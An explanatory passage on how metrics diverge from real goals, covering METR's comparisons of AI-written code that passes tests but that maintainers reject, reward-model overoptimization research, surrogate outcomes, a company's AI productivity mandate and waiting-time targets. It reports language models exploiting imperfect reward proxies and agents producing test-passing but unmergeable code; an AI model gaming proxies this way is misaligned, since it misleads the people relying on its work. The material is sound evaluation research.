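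Experts can also rate more of the items where the automatic ratings are least reliable, but Kim finds that this only modestly reduces the number of expert ratings needed. The reduction is up to 12.9 per cent when R² is 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for the other, and barely 2 per cent when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. All these calculations need an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overstates R², the main study will be too small.

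### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers would accept

Software provides some of the best evidence on how much a test can differ from the goal. Automatic tests check what a program does, while a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change (a pull request) into the shared code.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared test results with manual review in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 points. The tests were written by the programmers who originally did the tasks, and the agent never saw them. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests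 of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix submissions that had passed, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. By that estimate the agent had done useful work, though less than its test results implied.

The sample was tiny, and the reviewers came from METR rather than the projects and knew they were judging an AI agent. A larger study by METR (2026) addressed most of these problems. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks were 95 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems with automatic tests. The AI-written pull requests were mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers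 did not know who had written each one.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those 47. Without this baseline, the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency, which also affected good human work, would have counted against the AI models. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the code that passed the tests would not have been merged. Evaluators of any other kind of work can use the same method by including some unmarked, known good cases in the audit.

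A gap of this kind shows that the metric overstates the goal, but not that optimising the metric has made the overstatement worse, since the gap could have been just as wide all along. The evidence that optimisation has made it worse is weak. Test scores improved 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance did, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

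The study has other limits. The blinding was imperfect, since maintainers may have recognised an old merged change or the style of an AI model. They also worked without their usual automated tools. The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after feedback. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and newer models may do better. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. This seems fair, since in a small side check valid code failed the tests on only one of 27 problems.

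### Short-term metrics for slow outcomes

When the real outcome takes months, organisations often watch an early signal instead, which medical researchers call a *surrogate*. A good surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. Suppose the repair service uses "works after a week" as a surrogate for "works after a year". Under the old method, 90 of every 100 appliances work after a week and 80 after a year. A new quick patch gets 96 working after a week but only 70 after a year, because it strains another part. With either method, an appliance that fails in the first week never works at the end of the year, so the early result predicts the late one, even though switching to the patch improves the first and worsens the second.

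Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A well-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased the number of deaths. The paradox is possible whenever a change can affect the outcome other than through the surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. The central one is roughly that, once the surrogate is known, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the outcome. The quick patch fails this condition because, among appliances that work after a week, those given the old repair are more likely to last the year.

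The evaluator can look for such failures in past experiments that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a check of 200 experiments at Netflix. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with results at 63 days in 95 per cent of comparisons. But the later data supported launching only 79 per cent of the changes that the early data had favoured launching.

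An average can also hide groups of users for whom the surrogate is misleading. More time spent watching videos might mean that new users will stay and that heavy users are growing tired of the service. Amudala proposes a score for surrogates that takes this into account. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- *Correlation* (C) is the correlation between a change's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the long-term outcome across experiments, rescaled so that −1 becomes 0.
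- *Directional accuracy* (DA) is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign.
- *Fragility* (FR) is the share of user segments in which the effect on the surrogate has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

The score is 0.6 × C + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR). Amudala tested it on two public datasets. The first came from an advertising trial with 14 million observations, which he divided at random into 50 simulated experiments. Website visits were the surrogate, and purchases or similar "conversions" were the outcome. The second covered 7,176 users of a video app and gave 30 simulated experiments comparing personalised with random recommendations.

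| Best surrogate | Advertising | Video app |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Directional accuracy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fragility | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Overall score | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Decisions that match the long-term outcome | 100% | 97% |

The agreement in the last row is weak evidence for the method, because the long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video ones. Launching everything without looking at any data would have matched that outcome equally often. The data contained almost no harmful changes for the surrogate to miss, so we can't tell whether the method would catch one. Picking the surrogate by correlation alone led to the same decisions. The 50 advertising experiments are also random slices of a single trial, so their true effects are all the same and the correlation between them mostly reflects chance. Amudala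 acknowledges that simulated experiments lack the variety of real ones.

The fragility measure also has a problem, because it compares the surrogate in each segment with the long-term effect for everyone, not for that segment. If a change harms heavy users and the surrogate correctly falls for them, that segment counts as fragile. Amudala defends this on the grounds that a manager sees the segment's early signal and wants to know whether it supports the overall decision. An evaluator who wants to know whether the surrogate is misleading about heavy users should compare both effects within that group, and expect some disagreements by chance when the groups are small.

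PROXIMA raises a useful question, though its evidence is thin. An evaluator with real past experiments, including some that turned out badly, could answer that question with a simple table of signs by segment.

### A gold standard made of software

Measuring the goal at many levels of pressure on the metric would normally take thousands of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI avoided this by using one large reward model in place of human judges. Reward models predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use them to train language models. The researchers called the large model's score the "gold" reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels to imitate it.

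The researchers then optimised against a proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. With both methods the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

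R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones (it is the square root of a statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero, the starting level, at d = α/β. Going twice as far as the best point therefore wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies and more training data made the fall less severe.

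Errors that follow a bell curve could not have caused the fall alone, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism. The optimised answers were unlike anything in the proxy's training data, so the proxy scored them inaccurately.

Later experiments have found the same pattern in other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on scores from a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of a learned reward model. On medical questions, its gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to measure how much extra data helps. The best achievable gold reward grew only in line with the square root of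 the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by about 40 per cent when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, and under both formulas the returns from extra data diminish fast.

Fresh labels also help, with similar limits. Citing the 2022 paper, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline by less each time. In the 2022 paper's formula, which rests on simplifying assumptions, dividing the same optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, gives a gain proportional to log k. Going from one round to two therefore gives the same additional gain as going from eight to sixteen.

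*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing an imperfect proxy can make the true result rise and then fall, but can also make it improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. A proxy that always reads five points too high, for example, ranks every answer correctly and does no harm. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a peak is still to come or that a decline will continue. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks the relationship between proxy and true reward during training with a rolling correlation.

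### Blind spots and budget cuts

The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, but human experts can be wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A second panel watching the same video would also have approved. The larger study by Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences either, and lists this as future work.

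In any field, an expert panel can miss the same failures as the metric. If the auditor of the repair service uses the service's own checklist on the day of the repair, the audit will approve the same quick patches that the service approved. Adding auditors would make the result more precise without correcting this error. High agreement between the audit and the metric doesn't establish that both measure the same thing, a point Kim makes about automatic raters. Giving the auditors information that the metric lacks helps. For example, the evaluator can call some of the audited customers a month later and count how many repairs that passed the audit have since failed. If many have, the audit needs a different method before it needs a larger sample.

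Even a good audit is easy to cut when money is short, because the cut has no visible effect on the metric. If a manager reduces the audit from 880 cases per period to 220, the chance of detecting a fall from 92 to 88 per cent drops from 80 to 29 per cent. Even when such a fall occurs, the smaller audit will usually show "no significant decline", which a hurried reader may take as good news.

Stratifying and using the automatic labels are better first steps, since both reduce the cost without reducing the chance of detection. If they aren't enough, one full-sized audit a year gives better evidence about a lasting fall than four quarter-sized audits read separately. The evaluator should also write down in advance the smallest audit that would count as evidence. If the budget can't cover an audit of that size, the report should state that nobody has measured the goal.

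## Testing whether higher output came at the cost of quality

An evaluator with an independent measure of the goal can test a rise in output, the first of the three suspicious gains. The obvious test, comparing defect rates before and after the rise, often gives the wrong answer, usually because the newer work has had less time to fail.

### Giving old and new work the same time to fail

Suppose a workshop delivers 100 items in January and 200 in June, and its manager compares the two batches at the end of June. Five of the January items are faulty, a rate of 5 per cent, and customers have had time to find them all. Sixteen of the June items are faulty, a rate of 8 per cent, but only half of those faults have appeared so far. The manager sees eight complaints about the June batch, a rate of 4 per cent, and wrongly concludes that quality improved while output doubled.

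The evaluator can correct for this by tracking every item for the same length of time after delivery. This means counting only the faults that appear within a fixed period, say 30 days, and leaving out items delivered less than 30 days ago. If half of all faults appear within 30 days, the measured fault rate is 2.5 per cent for January and 4 per cent for June. Both figures are half the true rate, so they still correctly show that June's fault rate is 60 per cent higher than January's.

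This comparison works only if faults take as long to appear as they used to. If the workshop has replaced its screws with a glue that fails slowly, perhaps only a quarter of the June faults appear within 30 days. The 30-day rate for June is then 2 per cent, so the June batch looks better than the old one although it is worse. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison at 90 and 180 days to see whether faults in the new batch keep accumulating after those in the old batch have levelled off.

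Many organisations divide this month's complaints by this month's output, which understates the defect rate when complaints arrive late and output is growing. If complaints arrive a month late and output jumps from 100 to 200 items a month at a steady defect rate of 5 per cent, the first month at 200 shows five complaints over 200 items, or 2.5 per cent, half the true rate. The figure returns to 5 per cent a month later if output stays at 200, but it stays too low if output rises every month.

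### Counts, rates and kinds of work

An unchanged defect rate can hide a rise in the number of faulty items. If output doubles from 100 items a month to 200 and the defect rate stays at 5 per cent, the number of faulty items doubles from 5 to 10. Whether this is a problem depends on what the faults affect. Each customer runs the same risk as before, and 95 more people have a sound item. But a repair team that can fix seven items a month now falls behind by three a month, and if one fault can shut down a shared system, there will be twice as many shutdowns. To keep the number of faulty items at five, the defect rate would have to fall to 2.5 per cent. The evaluator should report both the count and the rate, and write down beforehand which of them the goal depends on.

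The extra work may also be of a different kind. Suppose the workshop's first 100 items were 50 simple ones, of which 2 per cent were faulty, and 50 complex ones, of which 8 per cent were faulty. The overall rate was 5 per cent. The later 200 are 150 simple items, with 3 per cent faulty, and 50 complex ones, with 10 per cent faulty. The overall rate falls to 4.75 per cent even though both kinds of work have got worse. Comparing each kind separately reveals the decline, and Kitagawa's split separates its effect on the overall rate from the effect of the change in mix.

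Changes in job size can also distort the defect rate. A worker who splits each job in two can halve the number of defects per job without preventing any. If job size can change, the evaluator needs a second denominator that is harder to split, such as finished products or hours of use.

### A company told to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer publicly set engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending on commercial AI coding tools, so the conditions were unusually favourable.

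The researchers used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much each group changed. Directly comparing users of AI with non-users would have been misleading, because the developers who adopted the tools early already produced far more than their colleagues. Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a rise of 50 per cent. Over the same months, colleagues whose use of AI has not changed go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10 per cent. The design attributes the difference to the tools, which is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or a rise of 36 per cent. It is "staggered" because developers started at different times, so the calculation aligns them by starting month.

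The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have followed the same trend. The developers' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. A developer who decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI would still distort the result.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It rose 2.31-fold on the company's own metric, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none that month. It is less certain how much of this increase came from the AI tools. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use had raised a developer's output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Averaged over all the months of use, the estimates range from 14 to 42 per cent depending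 on the method, and the lowest ones could be due to chance.

He and colleagues also looked for traces of gaming, much as a list of cheap routes would suggest:

| Way to raise the count | Trace it would leave | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| React to the target itself | A jump soon after the announcement, among users and non-users of AI | A rise of about 10% tied to the announcement; most of the gain followed each developer's own use of AI |
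| Split work into smaller pull requests | Smaller pull requests | Median size rose from 35 to 61 lines; the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22% |
| Add routine changes | Maintenance grows fastest | Maintenance grew 1.9-fold, features 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests |
| Work longer | More active days | Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and explain at most a fifth of the gain |

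These results make crude gaming unlikely but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't establish that the extra code was worth having. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, and the sorting into features and fixes relies on titles, which the tools also write.

### What happened to code review

The decline appeared in review, which the metric did not cover. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent and overtook human review soon after the mandate. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

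The change looks larger in counts than in rates. On these figures, about 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

Reviewers may leave fewer comments because they are reviewing less carefully, or because AI has already fixed the small faults. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviews with 24. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71 per cent agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and some interviewees said that AI now cleared up the small faults first. But developers also described fatigue and reviews that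 were shallow or skipped, and those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty in keeping up. These are opinions from the roughly 9 per cent of developers who answered, so they make both explanations plausible but do not measure either.

### Why the merge rate and the revert rate settle little

The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepts, is a natural check on quality. It fell slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent, and AI-written pull requests were as likely to be accepted as others by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence about quality because the process for accepting pull requests had changed.

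If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can hold steady while the work gets worse, as with the repair service's weaker check. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pull requests are sound, and strict reviewers accept all of those and 2 of the 10 unsound ones. The merge rate is 92 per cent. Later, contributors grow careless and only 84 of every 100 are sound, but lenient reviewers accept all of those and 8 of the 16 unsound ones. The merge rate is still 92 per cent, but four times as many unsound changes have entered the shared code.

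Evidence from after the merge is better, because bad code that slips past reviewers should cause trouble later. One sign of trouble is a revert, a pull request that undoes an earlier one. Across the company, reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, but total pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it doesn't rule out a smaller or slower decline. A bad change can be reverted only after someone notices it, and fewer people were now reading the code. If that made bad changes less likely to be noticed, the revert rate could stay steady while the defect rate rose. The comparison also mixes different kinds of work. AI use raised output by 44 per cent in repositories (stores of code) created since 2022 but by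 only 12 per cent in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. If newer code is easier to change safely, the shift towards it would hold the revert rate down.

Growing output can make the revert rate look too low, just as it can with a complaint rate, because late reverts are divided by a later month's larger number of pull requests. The effect was probably small here. Output grew by roughly 9 per cent a month, so even if every revert came a month late, the reported rate would have been only about 8 per cent too low.

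A bigger difficulty is that developers can leave a bad change in place and repair it with a new one instead of reverting it. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind of pull request. In early 2025 they made up about 14 per cent of the total, and growth at that pace would bring their share to about 20 per cent. An evaluator who measured defects by bug fixes instead of reverts would have concluded that quality was getting worse. That conclusion would also be shaky, since developers with faster tools may have been clearing a backlog of old faults.

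To separate these explanations, He and colleagues checked what each developer did next. In the seven days after an AI-written pull request was merged, its developer was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the developer was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, which faulty code should not cause. The difference between the two increases was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, both well within chance. These developers seem to have been busier in general, not especially busy with repairs.

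Comparing fixes with features is a good way to remove the effect of busyness, and other evaluators could copy it. But a fix that follows a change may not be related to it. Even in the ordinary case, authors followed 45.5 per cent of their pull requests with a fix in the same repository within a week, and many of those fixes must have been for something else. The test also misses any fault that a colleague repaired or that took more than two weeks to surface.

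After the mandate, AI-written pull requests in the study were about 7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which undo an earlier change. This isn't evidence that AI-written changes were sounder, because the figure doesn't measure how often people later undid those changes.

A blind audit of merged changes drawn at random from both periods, plus a count of outages and customer-reported faults, would be better evidence. The researchers could not count faults directly because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

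### Speed and complexity in open-source projects

Some damage to code never leads to a revert, because a program can work perfectly and still be so tangled that every later change takes longer. Three of the same researchers had already looked for this kind of damage in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. They compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not, again using difference-in-differences.

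In the first month after adoption, developers on the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period, they added an average of 28.6 per cent more lines, while the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not clearly change.

The effects on quality lasted. The researchers checked each project's code with a program that flags likely faults without running the code. The number of warnings rose by 30 per cent, and the program's score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42 per cent.

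Most of the increase came from the programs growing, because larger programs have more warnings and more complexity in total. When the researchers allowed for size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, much like the workshop that doubled its output while its defect rate stayed at 5 per cent. Complexity was still about 9 per cent higher than in comparable projects. The totals matter to the people who maintain the code, because they have to deal with all of it. The 9 per cent is the relevant figure for judging whether Cursor produces worse code, though it relies on a score designed for code that people wrote.

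Projects with more warnings or more complexity in one month added fewer lines in the next. But He et al. calculate that complexity would have had to grow far more than it did to cancel the whole gain in speed. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects remained faster in the months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, which fits this explanation.

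The data end in August 2025 and the tools have improved a great deal since, so the size of these effects may no longer hold. The lesson about choosing measures is more lasting. Complexity could have grown at the company with the doubling target while revert rates stayed flat, and its researchers would have missed it because they measured reverts but not complexity.

### Following the work to where people use it

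Another way to test a rise in output is to check whether it carries through to later stages of production. Code is worth little until it becomes part of a released program that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because a match from the week of adoption might have been using AI privately.

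The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: code autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An evaluator who measured commits would report a gain of 180 per cent, while one who measured releases would report 30 per cent. Both figures would be accurate, but releases are much closer to the goal. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to human bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review the changes and prepare each release, and they can't do this seventeen times as fast. The smaller gain doesn't mean that developers were gaming the metrics.

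They then checked whether people used the new software in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025. To compare older and newer apps fairly, the researchers counted use only in the first three months after launch (equal follow-up). Total use had not risen in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience.

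Low quality would explain this, but so would slow discovery, since users may take longer than three months to find a good app among so many new ones. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two. Following the same apps for a year would help to separate them, because only the good apps that users were slow to find should catch up. Ratings and downloads, the measures of use, also miss software that companies write for themselves, as the company with the doubling target might.

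### When poor quality causes the higher output

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug caused some users to see very poor search results. The poor results raised distinct queries per user by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Senior executives used both measures to judge Bing's progress, and many projects had incentives to raise them.

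When a search engine's ordinary results are bad, people search again, which adds queries. The advertisements also look more useful by comparison, so people click on more of them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more revenue at first, but then loses customers.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

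queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the number of users is fixed because the experimenters decide how many see each version, but sessions per user and queries per session can move in opposite directions. For example, a user might normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, making 20 queries. If the search results got worse, the same user might have 9 sessions with 2.5 queries in each, making 22.5. The total would rise by 12.5 per cent because the user needs more queries per session, even though they come back less often.

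Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure, reasoning that satisfied users return more often. They do not report how it moved in the experiment with the bug, so the case supports the measure but does not show that it would have caught the fault. Queries per session is harder to interpret. A rise may mean that users are struggling, but a fall may mean that they have given up, so a low number is good only if they found what they wanted.

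The same split works wherever unhappy customers create more activity. A helpline can answer more calls because it failed to solve callers' problems the first time. Counting callers and calls per caller separately would help expose this.

### Bunching just inside a target

If a hospital has to deal with patients within four hours, a wait of 3 hours 59 minutes counts as a success and one of 4 hours 1 minute as a failure, though there is hardly any difference for the patient. When a sharp limit like this affects behaviour, more cases than expected fall just inside it and fewer than expected just outside, which economists call *bunching*.

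The evaluator starts with the number of patients at each length of wait, fits a smooth curve to the waits well away from the limit, and uses that curve to estimate how many there would have been near it without the target. Here are some invented figures for one hospital:

| Wait (hours and minutes) | Expected patients | Actual patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3:40 to 3:50 | 38 | 38 |
| 3:50 to 4:00 | 36 | 96 |
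| 4:00 to 4:10 | 34 | 10 |
| 4:10 to 4:20 | 32 | 14 |
| 4:20 to 4:30 | 30 | 20 |
| 4:30 to 4:40 | 28 | 20 |

There are 60 more patients than expected just inside the limit and 60 fewer just outside, so the target appears to have moved 60 patients from one side to the other. Before accepting this, the evaluator should look for similar spikes at three and five hours, which would suggest that staff round times to the nearest hour.

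A spike shows that the target had an effect, but staff may have produced it by treating those 60 patients sooner, moving them to a ward to stop the clock, or writing down the wrong time. To find out which, the evaluator has to look at what happened to the patients.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tested whether a waiting-time target lowered the quality of care in England's emergency departments. From 2004, hospitals had to treat, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95 per cent. Managers who repeatedly missed it were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

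The response to the target looks like a classic case of gaming. The distribution of waiting times had a very large spike at four hours. The target also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients to wards. The extra admissions seem to have been mostly placeholders, since those patients received little further treatment. As a result, government payments to hospitals for ward care rose by about 5 per cent.

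Yet waits fell by an average of 21 minutes for patients affected by the target, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from one side of the limit to the other. Deaths within 30 days also fell by an estimated 14 per cent among affected patients. The reduction narrowed to 3 per cent after a year, which is still large for a rule about waiting times. A distorted metric is therefore not proof of harm, and an evaluator who looked only at the spike might have recommended abolishing a rule that was saving lives.

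The estimate is less secure than one from an experiment. The target applied to every public hospital in England at once, so there were no untargeted hospitals to compare them with, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004. Gruber and colleagues had to use the distribution of waiting times to estimate what would have happened without the target. They also assumed that staff did not select which patients to hurry through in a way that would affect the death rate. They checked this against the patients' recorded characteristics and found little difference, but staff may have noticed things about patients that nobody recorded.

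The researchers also tried to find out whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives. They compared patients with more and less serious conditions, and found that the target's effect on waits differed between the two groups but its effect on admissions did not. The fall in deaths also differed strongly. They then compared times when the wards were crowded with times when they were quiet. The target's effect on admissions differed, but its effect on waits hardly did, and the fall in deaths was about the same. This suggests that the shorter waits saved lives, though the researchers caution in their summary for VoxEU, an economics website, that this part of the evidence is not causal.

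## Testing whether a higher score came from avoided tasks

The evaluator can check whether a higher score came from avoided tasks by finding out what happened to every case that arrived. Interpreting the result is harder, because some cases are better left alone. For example, a surgeon is right to refuse to operate on a patient too frail to survive the operation, even though refusing lowers her coverage.

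### When declining is good judgement

Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions. System A answers them all and gets 70 right. System B answers only 40 and gets 36 right. B's accuracy on the questions it attempted is 90 per cent, against 70 per cent for A, but B has answered only 36 per cent of all the questions correctly. The figures are linked by

correct answers ÷ all questions = coverage × accuracy on attempted questions

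which for B is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Reporting coverage next to accuracy stops a reader from assuming that B is the better system, but it doesn't settle which one is.

Whether A or B scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and a blank earns nothing. A scores 70 − 30c and B scores 36 − 4c, so they tie when c is about 1.3. A leads 40 to 32 with a one-point penalty, and B leads 28 to 10 with a two-point penalty.

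Under the same scoring, answering a question with a chance p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, as it might for a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, the chance has to be above 90 per cent.

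In practice, a blank usually does some harm, because a customer may have to wait longer or a more expensive specialist may have to take over. If the penalty for each blank is half a point, B loses 30 points for its 60 blanks, and A stays ahead until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 2.5 points. The evaluator should therefore set both penalties when writing down the goal.

### The risk-coverage curve

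A may be just as good as B when it is equally selective. To find out, the evaluator has A state how confident it is in each answer, ranks the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate for the top 20, the top 40 and so on. Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a *risk-coverage curve*. Here are some invented figures for A, with its score if it had left the remaining questions blank at no cost:

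| Answers counted, most confident first | Right | Error rate | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 5% | 18 | 17 |
| 40 | 36 | 10% | 32 | 28 |
| 60 | 51 | 15% | 42 | 33 |
| 80 | 62 | 22.5% | 44 | 26 |
| 100 | 70 | 30% | 40 | 10 |

At 40 per cent coverage, A has the same error rate as B, so it could match B's 90 per cent accuracy by leaving 60 questions blank, without getting better at anything. A real improvement lowers the whole curve, so that the system makes fewer errors at the same coverage, whereas avoidance only moves the system along the same curve. The last two columns also show that A answers too many questions. Its score would be highest if it answered 80 with a one-point penalty per error, or 60 with a two-point penalty.

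The curve is useful only if the system is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If A were not, its error rate would be about 30 per cent at every level of coverage, and declining questions would lose right answers without improving accuracy. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call trading coverage for accuracy principled, but point out that researchers worked it out for single-step tasks. An AI agent that pauses halfway through a job may already have done something it can't undo.

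### Looking for avoided cases

Dividing successes by all arriving tasks, as in the repair example, shows whether the score is still higher when avoided tasks are counted. Several other tests help explain why coverage fell or find avoidance that doesn't show up in the totals.

If the arrival log records difficulty, the evaluator can calculate what the success rate would have been if the mix of cases had not changed. At the repair service, the success rate on attempted tickets rose from 74.0 per cent before the change to 82.6 per cent afterwards. The later rates were 88 per cent for easy tickets and 50 per cent for hard ones. Applying them to the original mix of 600 easy and 400 hard tickets gives a *standardised* rate of 72.8 per cent, slightly below the original 74.0 per cent. This assumes that the hard tickets the service attempted were typical of all hard tickets. If repairers picked the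 easier ones, the standardised rate is too high.

The evaluator can avoid that assumption by making a random share of cases compulsory, for example by marking one hard ticket in ten as compulsory when it arrives. If repairs work on 50 per cent of the hard tickets that repairers chose but 30 per cent of the compulsory ones, the repairers have been choosing the easier hard tickets. By the formula used earlier for audits, about 90 tickets of each kind are enough to detect that difference. Repairers should find out that a ticket is compulsory only when they try to decline it, because they might otherwise give compulsory tickets more or less care than usual.

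Requiring every case to be accepted would be dangerous where a refusal protects someone, as it often does in surgery. The evaluator can instead draw a random sample of declined cases and find out what happened to them. An independent expert can also review these cases as they appeared on arrival, mixed with accepted ones, and judge whether each was worth attempting. The two findings can differ, for instance if customers got their appliances repaired elsewhere but the service could have done most of the repairs itself.

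Another test compares doctors who are just short of a bonus target with doctors who have already reached it. If those just short of the target exclude more patients, and the two groups' patients are otherwise similar, the bonus is a likely reason, because a patient's fitness for a treatment doesn't depend on how close the doctor is to earning a bonus.

### Surgeons' report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but could use only the information in the records. A surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the records contain, and can improve a rating by turning away patients who are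 sicker than their records suggest.

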